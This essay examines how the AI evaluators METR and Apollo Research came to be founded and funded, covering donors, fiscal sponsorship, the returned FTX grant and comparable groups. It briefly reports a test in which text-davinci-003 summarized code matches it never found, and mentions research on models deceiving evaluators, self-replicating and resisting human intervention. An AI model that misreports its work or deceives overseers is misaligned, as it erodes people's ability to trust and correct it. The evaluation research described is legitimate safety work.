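By the end of 2023, the program had supported one project for every six expressions of interest. Over the next two years, it received 129 more expressions of interest but added only four projects. An outside group's odds were probably worse than one in six at first, because the 11 projects included some that Rethink Priorities had incubated itself. But the form took only 5 to 10 minutes to fill in, so many who submitted it may not have been serious candidates.

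Apollo might have found another sponsor if Rethink Priorities had turned it down. Rethink Charity, a separate organization, closed its own sponsorship program in 2022 because it believed other sponsors, such as Rethink Priorities, EV Operations and the Players Philanthropy Fund, could provide services at least as good for a comparable cost. Apollo also had an experienced team and some starter funding, which would have made it an attractive client.

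The funding was important because Rethink Priorities did not offer to find any. It invited applications from groups that already had money or expected to receive it. It would coordinate and review a project's grant applications, but according to its *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, it could not write them or speak to funders on the project's behalf. Apollo could have used a different sponsor if a donor had paid for it, but it would have needed donors under any sponsor.

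### Why Apollo stayed for nearly 32 months

When Apollo announced itself in May 2023, it intended to leave Rethink Priorities after 6 to 12 months. It announced its departure on 20 January 2026, almost 20 months after the 12-month mark.

Apollo Research (2026) gave reasons for becoming a public benefit corporation but did not explain why it had taken so long to leave its host, probably because it had not settled on a legal form. At launch, it was choosing between a nonprofit and a company with limits on profit. It said the choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that both made money and improved safety. It also worried that selling audits would give it bad incentives. By 2026, it had decided that demand for its work was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet, and it had started building a product to monitor AI agents.

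If Apollo had set up its own charity in 2024, it might have had to move its staff and contracts again two years later. Staying with a sponsor meant paying the fee for longer but kept both options open. Apollo's leaders were also short of time because they were still spending much of it on fundraising in late 2024.

Under Model A, whatever a project's staff produce belongs to the sponsor, and a charity can't simply give its assets to a company. When Apollo left its sponsor, its new company hired a valuation firm to price the intellectual property it wanted, then bought it from the nonprofit at that price.

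### Did the hosts make it cheap to start?

Hosting does not appear to have reduced Apollo's startup costs so much that a modest grant was enough. Rethink Priorities had five full-time staff for its seven sponsored projects in 2023, or about 0.7 of a person per project. At Apollo's budget of $200,000 per employee, that much help would have cost $143,000 a year, about 9 percent of the $1.6 million Apollo needed for its first eight people. A 14 percent fee on that $1.6 million would have been $224,000. Apollo may therefore have paid more for its sponsor than it would have spent on equivalent staff, though staff could not have given it charitable status or taken on its legal risks.

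Apollo mainly gained speed from Rethink Priorities' sponsorship. Its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, said the sponsorship let it launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own" and saved time and effort that Apollo could put into its core work. Rethink Priorities published his testimonial to attract new clients, so it was unlikely to choose a critical one. But Akin's claim is more modest than another on the same page, in which Sarah Pomeranz, who runs Consultants for Impact, attributed nearly 90 percent of her group's impact over the past year to time and staff that sponsorship had made possible.

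ARC Evals is a better example of a cheap start. Its first few months cost much less than its later expansion, and it could borrow an office, take on summer fellows and use its host's legal status. But access to GPT-4 and Claude, which it could not have bought, probably saved it the most time.

### Who paid for the hosts

The hosts also relied on donors. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn were ARC's largest known supporters, although about half of ARC's income in 2022 and 2023 doesn't appear in published grants. Open Philanthropy also provided most of Redwood's money and was a major funder of Rethink Priorities. The support the hosts could offer therefore depended partly on the main funders.

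Much of the help ARC Evals received from its hosts was donor money that arrived indirectly. Open Philanthropy's share is zero in the narrowest count of the group's funding, but it helped fund both the organization that employed Barnes and the one that provided her desks and trained several of her first employees. The narrow count therefore understates how much she relied on Open Philanthropy, though nobody can calculate the difference without knowing what the desks and training cost.

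Apollo, by contrast, paid its sponsor a fee out of grants already in Apollo's total, so adding the value of the sponsorship would count the same money twice unless other donors were subsidizing the program. Any subsidy was probably small. Rethink Priorities expected its seven projects to spend $6.45 million in 2024, when it had four full-time staff on the program for much of the year. A 14 percent fee would have brought in about $903,000, or $226,000 per staff member. Even a 10 percent fee would have brought in $161,000 per staff member.

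If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding AI safety in 2022, Barnes could have lost her office and her best source of recruits, and ARC would have had less money to employ her. Apollo would have lost its largest donor in 2023, but it could still have hired a fiscal sponsor with whatever it raised from Tallinn and others.

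## What founders and funders said about why the groups began

Barnes said in 2023, 2024 and 2025 that her group needed more people, while Hobbhahn said in 2023 that Apollo needed more money. Apollo's leaders were still looking for funding at the end of 2024. The funders published much shorter explanations than the founders did, often a sentence or two attached to a grant.

### How Barnes came to start ARC Evals

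Barnes told Filan in 2024 that ARC Evals began gradually. She left OpenAI for ARC and worked on evaluations, which at first meant "talking with Paul [Christiano] and thinking about stuff", including what a good AI company should do. The work then "became increasingly a real organization". If she remembered this correctly, ARC hired a researcher to explore an idea, presumably with money donors had given for its general work, and no donor had to approve a proposal for a new evaluator in 2022.

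TIME reported that she wanted a neutral third party to develop evaluations, and some of her later remarks fit that motive. In 2025 she told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, about colleagues at OpenAI who, when questioned, would admit to a 10 or 20 percent chance that their work would kill everyone. The number "just wasn't really connecting" for them, she said. She also thought that people who joined AI companies to change their colleagues' minds had a bad record, because many had given up and left. But she was speaking about the field in general, three years after her own resignation, and she may have formed some of these views after she left.

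Beth Barnes had helped OpenAI develop safety targets and had checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release, according to METR's staff profile *Beth Barnes*. She could probably have stayed at the company and done similar work, with a salary and more equity.

Barnes could not have used her OpenAI equity to fund ARC Evals in its first months, so she needed outside money to hire anyone in 2022. OpenAI let shareholders sell only at intervals, and Barnes told Filan that she sold her shares in 2023. Before selling, she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of them through the charity Founders Pledge.

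### What she meant to build

Barnes gave a conference talk in early 2023, when OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was still one of the most capable public models. The talk is better evidence of her original intentions than the later interviews, because she didn't yet know how the project would turn out.

Barnes argued that a company might release a catastrophically dangerous model because it wrongly believed the model was safe, or because it knew the risk but expected a rival to go ahead anyway. A good evaluation would correct the mistaken belief and give companies a basis for shared commitments, so that none of them had to fear being undercut. She wanted to write the standard and sign up a few friendly companies before governments became heavily involved. Lawmakers could then make the finished standard mandatory. She hoped this would give safety researchers perhaps an extra year at a time when models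 were very capable.

She had also already tested language models. In one test, text-davinci-003 had to add a feature to the program it was running in. It searched the code, got a blank result, and summarized matches it had not found. ARC Evals therefore had tasks, software and a method for studying failures before the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced its grant that April.

Barnes was less sure how the project would reduce risk. She told the audience that she didn't know exactly how it would, and that she expected to find out within a year or so whether the approach was working. A donor who gave at that point was funding an approach that might not work, and would have had good reasons to wait.

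She told 80,000 Hours that the early aim of Responsible Scaling Policies was to keep the total risk of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent. By 2025 she thought the world was far from meeting that goal, and that METR should perhaps concentrate on basic precautions that might cut the risk from 30 percent to 20 percent.

### Why Barnes talked about hiring

Barnes ended the 2023 talk by asking people to apply for jobs. She said ARC Evals had received few applications, partly because people assumed it already had enough candidates. She said little about funding, except that a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model could reasonably spend a few percent of that on checking it.

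She didn't mention donations, but that is only weak evidence that money didn't matter. She was speaking to possible recruits, so she had a reason to talk about vacancies, and ARC was already paying her team.

In 2024 she told Filan that groups like hers could get funding to pay large numbers of people more easily than academics could. This mattered because making a good test involves a lot of tedious work, such as organizing those people and checking the data for errors. Academics can get much of the credit for a data set without doing this work properly.

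By 2025 she was saying that difficulty hiring technical staff, rather than fundraising, had limited METR's growth. METR roughly matched the cash salaries at AI companies but had no equity to offer. She guessed that it might need to pay ten times as much to compete with the companies' equity, and accepted that more money would help with hiring to some extent.

METR had announced its support through the Audacious Project the year before. A group with generous donors will naturally be short of something other than money, but it may still be unable to survive without those donors. Her remarks are good evidence that more money would not have changed METR much in 2025, but they are little help in judging how much its first funding mattered in 2022.

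### How Apollo's founders found each other

Hobbhahn was much earlier in his career than Barnes. According to his online CV, he was working on a PhD in Tübingen and was a part-time research fellow at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, until April 2023. ARM Fund had awarded his research stipend partly because of his record of publishing safety research online. The stipend's stated purpose did not include starting an organization.

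In the winter of 2022–23, Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. His cohort of 58 worked online for six weeks and then spent two months together in Berkeley. In an undated testimonial on his MATS page, *Marius Hobbhahn*, he wrote that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explained that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the program let many of Apollo's founders watch each other work without having to commit to anything.

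His explanation is believable, even though MATS benefits from publishing an enthusiastic testimonial. People rarely give up other jobs to join a new group run by strangers, and a grant can't quickly create the trust they need.

The testimonial also shows why credit for a founding can add up to more than 100 percent. If Apollo needed Hobbhahn, the contacts he made at MATS and a large first grant, then removing any one of them would have prevented the founding, so each can be given full credit for it. MATS may have been essential even if Open Philanthropy was too.

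The research Hobbhahn published from MATS was about how neural networks work internally, including "double descent", a pattern in which a model's errors fall, rise and fall again as the model grows. It shows he had relevant skills before Apollo's grants, but it was not a plan for an organization to test models for deception.

### What Apollo said when it asked for money

By the end of May 2023, Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues had published *Announcing Apollo Research*, which proposed testing models' behavior and developing interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model. They expected sufficiently capable models to fool every purely behavioral test, so evaluators would eventually need to look inside.

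In a reply to a reader, Hobbhahn said Apollo's behavioral work would start by giving a model a lot of help and testing it for separate components of deception, such as having goals or understanding its situation. Apollo would then test for deception more generally, reduce the help, and study which training methods made models more deceptive. The founders said their research could be useful even if no AI company ever let them audit a model. By the time they announced Apollo, they already had promising early results from an interpretability experiment.

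The founders also compared Apollo with ARC Evals, saying it would be "narrow and deep" and concentrate on deception, while ARC Evals covered more kinds of dangerous ability. They thought a second team would be worthwhile even without these differences, because its mistakes would be somewhat independent of the first team's.

Apollo's main complaint was a lack of money. It described itself as "heavily bottlenecked by funding" and said it was putting off hiring for that reason. Within a week, after changing its hiring plans, it raised its estimate of how much extra money it could use from $4–6 million to $7–10 million. These statements were part of an appeal to donors, and a group asking for money has a reason to say that money is the only thing holding it back.

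But the founders did hire once they had more money. Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in roughly the eight months before May 2024, according to *Apollo Research 1-Year Update* (2024). The growth therefore began around September 2023, after Open Philanthropy and Manifund's donors had made their first grants. The timing suggests that the grants affected Apollo's size within months, and it is better evidence of their effect than the appeal.

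Apollo's launch announcement named eight people, but the group started with seven. Jérémy Scheurer was due to join a few months later, and Beren Millidge soon left for a different opportunity. The early payroll was therefore probably a little smaller than it would have been with all eight, and the starter funding would have lasted somewhat longer.

### A company instead of a charity

At launch, Apollo's founders were considering a profit-limited company as a possible alternative to donations. Hobbhahn and colleagues mentioned selling audits, tests that try to break a model's safeguards, and interpretability tools, though they would have preferred to be funded entirely by philanthropic or public money.

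This is unusually useful because the founders wrote it before they knew how much donors would give. Without philanthropy, some of them might have tried to start a business, but they might not have found investors, because none of those products had an established market and the founders were promising not to maximize profit. Apollo could also have ended up doing different research, since customers are more likely to pay for an audit than for basic interpretability research.

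Apollo was still pursuing the charitable plan in late 2024. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), its own US foundation gained nonprofit status in the last quarter of that year, and Apollo expected to leave its fiscal sponsor in the next quarter. Instead, it stayed with the sponsor for another year and left as a public benefit corporation.

Fundraising was the one problem from its first-year report that Apollo had not been able to solve. By then it had contracts with governments and AI companies, and many donors, but it wanted recurring commitments of at least a million dollars from philanthropists. Its leaders wanted to hire more people and pay salaries that were "less uncompetitive", and they again asked for donations in the same document. Apollo had about nine months' money in hand, so it was not about to close, but that was not much for a group that wanted to offer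 long-term jobs.

### The funders' reasons

Open Philanthropy explained its first grant to Apollo in one paragraph. It wrote that Apollo would study how to evaluate whether models were aligned and safe, focusing on interpretability and deception, and also planned to work on governance. The founders' announcement had already listed all of this work. The similarity suggests that Open Philanthropy was backing the founders' plan, though a description written after private discussions would look much the same.

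When Longview described its grant to ARC Evals, it mainly explained how the group would use the money. By then ARC Evals had published its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, so the grant supported a project already under way.

Later in 2023, Hobbhahn published an argument that the field needed more AI safety organizations. A senior program officer at Open Philanthropy who worked on technical AI safety grants replied that it wanted to spend more in the area and was interested in some possible new groups. But the officer warned readers that they might not find it easy to get money for one, and was "very uncertain" about how to seed new research organizations. Open Philanthropy therefore seems not to have had a list of groups it wanted somebody to start.

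In the same discussion, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said they believed Open Philanthropy had only one person making technical AI safety grants. The manager guessed that many other institutional funders took their cues from Open Philanthropy, especially on technical work they felt unable to judge. The manager named Lightspeed Grants and Manifund, both of which supported Apollo, as exceptions.

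If this was right, a refusal from Open Philanthropy could have cost Apollo more than the grant itself, because other institutions might have taken the refusal as a warning. Apollo would still have had a chance with Lightspeed and Manifund, which together gave it nearly $600,000 in its first year. But the manager was giving an impression of competitors, not reporting how they had decided about Apollo.

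### Who approached whom

SFF chose among applications, and Apollo asked for money publicly on Manifund, so for these grants at least, the founders approached the funders. But some of the people involved already knew each other. Evan Hubinger, one of the three regrantors who first backed Apollo on Manifund, had been Hobbhahn's mentor at MATS, so he knew Hobbhahn's work firsthand and did not have to rely on a written proposal.

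Contacts like this make it harder to tell who approached whom. A founder may talk to a grantmaker for months before applying, and the grantmaker may encourage the idea or suggest changes, so the application shows only the outcome of those talks.

The best reason to suspect that a funder helped shape ARC Evals is that Karnofsky advised it while working at Open Philanthropy. He could have encouraged Barnes to pursue the idea or persuaded others to take it seriously. But when Barnes described the project's beginnings to Filan, she mentioned her conversations with Christiano. Karnofsky's role shows that a major funder's staff were close to the work, but not that they proposed it.

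AI companies also made some of the early approaches. Barnes told Filan that OpenAI contacted her group as part of a wider program to let outsiders probe GPT-4, and that the group got early access to Anthropic's Claude in a similar way. At least two companies therefore wanted this kind of testing in ARC Evals' first year. An evaluator started by somebody else might have found the same interest if the companies had trusted its staff.

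Apollo Research reported that "a large philanthropic donor" had commissioned it in 2024 to design a program to support interpretability research. Lee Sharkey, one of Apollo's founders, wrote a long review of the field's open problems as part of the work. Apollo was more than a year old when it received the commission, and other grants had already helped to build it.

### The case for the founders and the case for the funders

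The order of events supports the founders' account. Barnes left a well-paid job, developed tests and recruited a team before any donor made a grant that named ARC Evals. Apollo's researchers had agreed on a plan, and many had worked together, before Open Philanthropy's grant in June. They accepted lower salaries than they could probably have earned elsewhere.

Founders may also have been scarce. *AI safety undervalues founders* says the field's pay and status push people toward research jobs and away from starting organizations. It names Barnes and Hobbhahn among those who founded successful groups anyway. If few capable people are willing to start organizations, a funder could not easily have replaced either of them.

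One reason to credit the funders is that Apollo's plan required a full-time team costing about $1.6 million a year. Hobbhahn could write a research agenda while finishing his PhD, but he couldn't pay seven colleagues. Without a large grant, a few of them might have worked together part-time or gone to AI companies, and the rest would have needed other jobs. Donors had already funded the charity that employed Barnes, and she could not yet sell her OpenAI shares.

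These arguments are compatible. The founders probably supplied the idea and the decision to start, while the funders determined how many people could work on it and, for Apollo, apparently when hiring began. Barnes had more freedom than Hobbhahn because ARC could employ her while the project was still small. Apollo tried to start with a full team, so it needed much more money upfront.

### Would METR's staff have done similar work anyway?

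A new organization adds less to a field if its employees would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere. In 2026, Barnes wrote in an online discussion that METR had not used up much of the AI safety field's scarce talent. She estimated that only two or three current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining.

A commenter disagreed. This person recognized about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, named 14 of them, including Barnes, and argued that they would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist.

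Barnes went through the names. Some had done only fellowships, part-time contracts or student projects, and one had come straight from an undergraduate degree. Others had worked in grantmaking or operations, which she had not counted as technical work. But she accepted a few of the commenter's examples, was unsure about another, and added one the commenter had missed. That brought her count to about five or six, including herself. She agreed that her original wording was an overstatement, but still thought METR had not done much harm to the supply of technical researchers.

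Barnes and the commenter were partly counting different people. Barnes counted those who had left a full-time technical safety job, while the commenter counted those who already cared enough about AI safety to find another way to work on it. A student who had spent three summers on safety research would not fit Barnes's definition but might well have joined another safety group after graduating.

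An example with invented values illustrates the effect on METR's net contribution. If the 14 people the commenter counted as already committed to safety were about half the staff, METR had roughly 28 employees. Suppose those 14 would have done work elsewhere that was 80 percent as useful, and the rest would have done nothing for safety. METR's net gain is then equivalent to 16.8 workers (14 plus a fifth of 14), or 60 percent of its staff. With six committed people instead of 14, the gain is 23.2 workers, or 83 percent.

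The value of the alternative work can matter as much as the head count. If the commenter's 14 people would have done work only 30 percent as useful elsewhere, METR's net gain is 23.8 workers, or 85 percent. Barnes had reasons to think the alternatives were worse. She told 80,000 Hours that most alignment and interpretability research would be better done outside AI companies, and in the 2026 discussion she listed more than 20 experienced safety researchers who had gone to Anthropic. Some of METR's staff might have followed them. But METR, which she runs, competes with those companies for staff, so she is not neutral about which job is more useful.

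The commenter's argument also affects how much METR's founding added. If many people were already committed to AI safety and looking for work, someone could have staffed an evaluator without Barnes, or with a different donor, so creating METR made less difference. But the 2026 staff list is poor evidence of whom Barnes could have hired in 2022, because two of the experienced people on it had joined very recently.

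### People who had plans but no organization

Founders who succeeded can remember having a plan before they had money. Judging how much the plan mattered would also require accounts from people who had plans but never got an organization going, and those people seldom give interviews about it.

A few of them replied to Hobbhahn's 2023 argument for more organizations. He had written that Apollo's hiring round attracted many more good candidates than Apollo could employ, perhaps enough to staff a handful of new groups. He admitted that he was biased because he had just started an organization. Barnes had complained of almost the opposite problem, too few applicants, although her more recent complaint is about a lack of senior people.

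One commenter, a machine-learning engineer, had led a team and spent about a year and a half on independent safety research. The engineer had been turned down by several safety organizations and wanted to start a group, claiming to have enough ideas for a handful of employees, but later added that the post had led to a good job instead. Another commenter said they had friends who would leave their software jobs for at least a year if somebody funded an interpretability lab. A third had applied to several startup incubators and venture capital funds without success, and thought a co-founder would have helped.

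These commenters chose to reply to a post about starting organizations, so they are not a representative sample, and some may have had weak plans. But their replies show that ideas for organizations and willingness to start them were more common than new organizations. Barnes had Christiano's support and a job at ARC, and Hobbhahn had colleagues he knew from MATS. The commenters who wanted to found something were looking for money, partners or both.

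## Evidence from a returned grant and from evaluators founded on other money

ARC lost a $1.25 million grant only months after it hired Barnes. The money came from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The staff of the foundation's Future Fund resigned the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). Of the events in METR's and Apollo's early history, this loss comes closest to testing whether other donors would replace a lost one.

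### What happened to the FTX money

ARC decided that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. According to Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX*, it set the money aside until it could work out how to return it. ARC called the decision particularly straightforward because it had not spent most of the grant and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". By 2024 it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses.

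Returning FTX money was not unusual. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University had agreed to give back its gifts, valued in a lawsuit at about $5.5 million. ProPublica reached its own agreement with the managers of the bankrupt companies that November. ARC's statement that it expected the loss to do it little harm is more useful evidence than its decision to return the money.

ARC's accounts are consistent with its statement. It ended 2022 with total assets of $4,716,204, according to Give Freely, and net assets of $3,363,150, so it owed about $1.35 million. If $1.25 million of this was the FTX money, its other debts came to about $100,000, which is plausible for a nonprofit with eight employees. In that case, ARC probably didn't count the grant as income, so the grant wouldn't explain any of the 2022 income that has no published source. The debt was apparently gone a year later, when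 ARC's total assets ($7,411,763, according to Cause IQ) were only about $280,000 more than its estimated net assets.

ARC's net assets of $3.4 million would have covered more than two years of spending at its 2022 rate, so it was in no danger of closing. But charities often count a grant when the donor promises it, before the money arrives, so the $3.4 million may include both Open Philanthropy's November grant of $1.25 million and Tallinn's $2,179,000 from the same half-year. Together these total $3,429,000, slightly more than ARC's net assets. If ARC counted both in 2022, it would have had no reserves without them after setting aside the FTX money.

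### Was Open Philanthropy's grant a replacement?

Open Philanthropy's November grant was for exactly the amount ARC had decided to return. The timing also fits. On 16 November (the date given in EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*), Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups affected by the collapse, including those that had received FTX money and wanted to set it aside for creditors. Its *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* was for requests "to fill the resulting funding gap", which is close to ARC's phrase. Cause IQ's 2023 tax data also lists Karnofsky among ARC's officers. If he already held a post there in 2022, his colleagues at Open Philanthropy could have heard about the gap very quickly.

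There are also reasons for doubt. Open Philanthropy may have planned to renew its March 2022 support anyway, since it described the grant as following that support and did not mention FTX. Its call for applications opened only two weeks before the end of November. The call promised fast answers to urgent requests, but ARC hardly had an urgent one, since most of the FTX money was still in the bank.

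The amount could also be a coincidence. A month later, Open Philanthropy gave $625,000 to another AI safety nonprofit (*FAR AI — General Support (2022)*). ARC's two-year grant came to exactly the same amount per year, so this may just have been a convenient size for a grant to a small research group.

Open Philanthropy's later records don't show whether its grant to ARC replaced the FTX money. Open Philanthropy published a total of $753,162 for individuals whose career plans FTX's collapse had upset, and noted that organizations funded through the same call appear on other pages. ARC's grant could therefore be a replacement even though its page doesn't mention FTX. The matching amounts are some evidence that it was, but ARC wrote of "supporters" in the plural, and Tallinn's grant was large enough to replace the FTX money by itself.

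### How much the loss proves

Suppose Open Philanthropy's grant did replace the FTX money. The table shows what that would have done to ARC's published grants for 2022.

| Funder | With the FTX grant | With Open Philanthropy's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | $2,179,000 (59%) | $2,179,000 (59%) |
| FTX Foundation | $1,250,000 (34%) | $0 |
| Open Philanthropy | $265,000 (7%) | $1,515,000 (41%) |
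| Total | $3,694,000 | $3,694,000 |

ARC would have recovered all the money, but from two funders instead of three. Those two donors made it safe to lose FTX's funding, but ARC would then have depended more on each of them. If Open Philanthropy had also withdrawn, Tallinn would have been the only large donor left on the list.

Open Philanthropy also warned applicants that it expected to set a higher standard than before and might turn down a sizable fraction of them. FTX's collapse therefore left more AI safety groups needing money and made the largest remaining funder choosier.

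ARC was in a much better position than many other FTX grantees. Longterm Wiki, citing Reuters, reports that Korbinian Kettnaker, a PhD student at Cambridge, had to drop out when his FTX funding fell through. ARC had already received its money, had a well-known founder, and had taken a grant from Open Philanthropy earlier that year. Its experience is good evidence that an established nonprofit could replace one donor, but weaker evidence about a new group like Apollo, which had no published work when it first asked for money.

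The FTX grant may also have affected METR's founding, even though ARC eventually returned the money to FTX's creditors. When Barnes joined in the summer of 2022, the only other published grant ARC had received was Open Philanthropy's $265,000. If the FTX money had arrived by then, it made up 83 percent of the two grants combined. A nonprofit with $1.5 million can more easily hire somebody to explore a new idea than one with $265,000, even if it never spends the difference. ARC also had donors whose gifts haven't been published, so it might well have hired her anyway.

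### Who else began testing models

Several other organizations began testing AI models or looking for weaknesses in them at about the same time, and some had other kinds of funding.

| Organization | Began | Legal form at the start | Early money | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Summer 2022 | Project inside a charity | ARC's general funds | Whether a model can act and copy itself unaided |
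| FAR.AI | 2022 | Nonprofit | Open Philanthropy, SFF | How models fail under attack |
| UK AI Safety Institute | April 2023, as a taskforce | Part of a government department | £100 million from the government | Misuse, social harm, safeguards, loss of control |
| Apollo | May 2023 | Project sponsored by a charity | Open Philanthropy, Tallinn | Deception |
| Irregular | 2023 | Company | Open Philanthropy, customers, later venture capital | Hacking and defenses against it |

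All five evaluators began in 2022 or 2023. Interest in AI was rising quickly, and somebody would probably have started an evaluator in those years even if a particular donor had refused to fund one. But the three that started in 2023 could all learn from ARC Evals, so they don't show what the field would have looked like without it.

### A government evaluator

The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, is the best evidence that some evaluation work would have happened without philanthropy. The Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in April 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the Taskforce's initial funding as £100 million. That was roughly 35 times the $3.5 million in grants that named ARC Evals, although the Taskforce's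 job also included finding uses for AI in the public sector. In the same paper, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The government would have had that reason to act even if ARC Evals had not existed.

The Taskforce had money before it had researchers. When Ian Hogarth became its chair in June 2023, the department employed one researcher working on the most advanced AI, who had three years' experience. Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the team had 150 years of combined experience by the end of October. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that its hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join a government that could not match their pay. Even so, it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By comparison, METR took nearly two years to reach 20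 employees.

Philanthropy had already funded some of the organizations the government drew on. In September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that it would work closely with ARC Evals before that autumn's international summit on AI safety, and that Christiano had joined its advisory board. The taskforce's recruits included people who had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organizations, and at least five of them, including Apollo, received grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that year. SFF lists the other four in its first round of 2023: ARC Evals, Redwood ($1,098,000), the Collective Intelligence Project ($300,000) and the Center for AI Safety ($22,000).

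Without these groups, the Taskforce could still have tested whether people could misuse models. It had senior intelligence officials on its advisory board and worked with Trail of Bits, a commercial cybersecurity firm. Its work on loss of control looks more dependent on donors. The department planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, replicate themselves and adapt to human attempts to intervene. Apollo specialized in studying deception by models, and ARC Evals had already tested models for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation".

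Researchers had worried about both dangers before either group existed, so the overlap doesn't prove that the government copied its plans from METR or Apollo. But the Taskforce was then working with Apollo on loss of control, and ARC Evals was helping it assess risks from models just beyond the current ones. Apollo Research's *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) also gave the Taskforce policy advice. Without METR and Apollo, the government would probably have taken up these subjects later or in less depth.

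METR later borrowed from the institute in turn. In 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use, and METR built its own testing platform, Hawk, on it.

A government can also get access in ways that a small charity can't. Several large AI companies promised the UK early access to their models in June 2023, when the Taskforce had almost no technical staff and no record of evaluations. ARC Evals had gotten its access through people the companies already knew. The department also argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because the testers need very sensitive information.

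But government testing would have been a poor substitute for METR, because it came later and outsiders learned less from it. The UK government launched the AI Security Institute on 2 November 2023, almost eight months after ARC published its account of testing GPT-4. The institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until it published its first report on overall trends, by which time it had tested more than 30 models.

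### A company with a philanthropic grant

Irregular appears to show that customers and investors would have paid for evaluations. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) reports that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Lahav had been an AI researcher at IBM, and Nevo a development manager at Google Research.

By September 2025 the company had 25 employees, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. It had earned millions of dollars, and its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government. It had also raised $80 million, which Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised it, described as seed and Series A funding, typically a startup's first rounds of investment.

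But Irregular had also received a large philanthropic grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs — Technological Risk Mitigation*, the company received a two-year, $6.8 million grant in February 2024 for software and analysis to reduce the security risks of new technologies. This was more than Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo and two to ARC, which totaled $5.2 million.

Lahav and Nevo started the company the year before the grant, so the grant can't explain why they founded it. It may explain how the company operated for another year and a half before announcing any venture capital. By then it had famous customers and substantial revenue to show investors. Without the grant, the founders might have looked for investors sooner, and their careers at large technology companies would have helped. Or they might have relied on customer revenue and grown more slowly.

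Lahav also had early links to the nonprofit side of the field. He co-wrote both versions of a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, the first published in 2023. Sella Nevo (not the Nevo who co-founded Irregular), Karpur and colleagues at RAND wrote the final version with him. RAND was also one of the Taskforce's partners. Irregular is therefore less separate from the donor-funded groups than its legal form suggests.

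Irregular shows that AI companies will pay for at least one kind of evaluation. It tests whether models can get past antivirus software or carry out attacks by themselves, and it develops defenses. Irregular tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with simulated attacks on computer networks. Sequoia Capital writes in *Partnering with Irregular* that Anthropic and the UK government both use one of Irregular's frameworks, though Sequoia led the investment in the company and has a reason to praise it.

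Businesses bought security tests long before they had language models, so a cybersecurity evaluator could sell something customers understood. It is much less clear who would have paid in 2022 to learn whether a model could copy itself to another server. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, so a commercial version would have had to work differently from the start, and it might have moved toward cybersecurity because the customers were there.

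### Another nonprofit with the same donors

FAR.AI, founded in 2022, provides little evidence about what would have happened without philanthropy, because it relied on the same funders. It received $625,000 from Open Philanthropy and two grants totaling $3,091,000 from the SFF round in which ARC Evals received $3,247,000. Together, the two organizations received about 31 percent of the money in that round.

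FAR.AI's grants are more useful for judging what donors would have done without Barnes. If ARC Evals had never applied, SFF's algorithm would have had another $3.2 million to recommend, and FAR.AI was among the applicants SFF's recommenders already liked. The money would probably still have gone to AI safety or a related cause. But FAR.AI mostly did technical research, such as studying how AI systems fail under deliberate attack, and it organized workshops for other researchers. More money for FAR.AI would not necessarily have produced a team that tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

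FAR.AI also had no host early on. SFF's list for the first half of 2023 shows FAR.AI as the receiving charity for its own grants, at a time when ARC Evals was still part of ARC. So a new group could become a charity within about a year, although FAR.AI's founders may have had to do paperwork that Barnes avoided.

By 2025, FAR.AI's funding was much broader. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for that year's commitments: Open Philanthropy, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which an association of AI companies supports. These funders gave three years after FAR.AI began, when it already had published research and an established team, so their support doesn't show that they would have backed a new evaluator in 2022.

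### Groups that never formed

The table leaves out anyone who tried to found an evaluator and failed, so it makes founding one look easier than it was.

The number of failed attempts matters a lot for judging how much a group depended on its donors. Suppose there are five donor-funded evaluators. If donors accept 80 percent of serious proposals, those five came from about six attempts. If donors accept only 20 percent, they came from 25, and 20 groups never opened. The surviving groups are the same either way, but a founder who lost a donor could expect to find another at the 80 percent rate, while at 20 percent the loss would usually end the project.

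The published records don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they leave out refusals. Five months after Open Philanthropy asked FTX's former grantees to apply for help, a reader asked under the announcement how many grants it had made and their total value, but nobody replied. Rethink Priorities' acceptance figures don't help much either, because it was choosing projects to host rather than fund.

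Failed founders also have little reason to write about a group that never existed. Kettnaker's case became public because a journalist was investigating FTX. Someone who drafted a plan for an evaluator in 2022, was refused funding and took another job would probably have left no public record.

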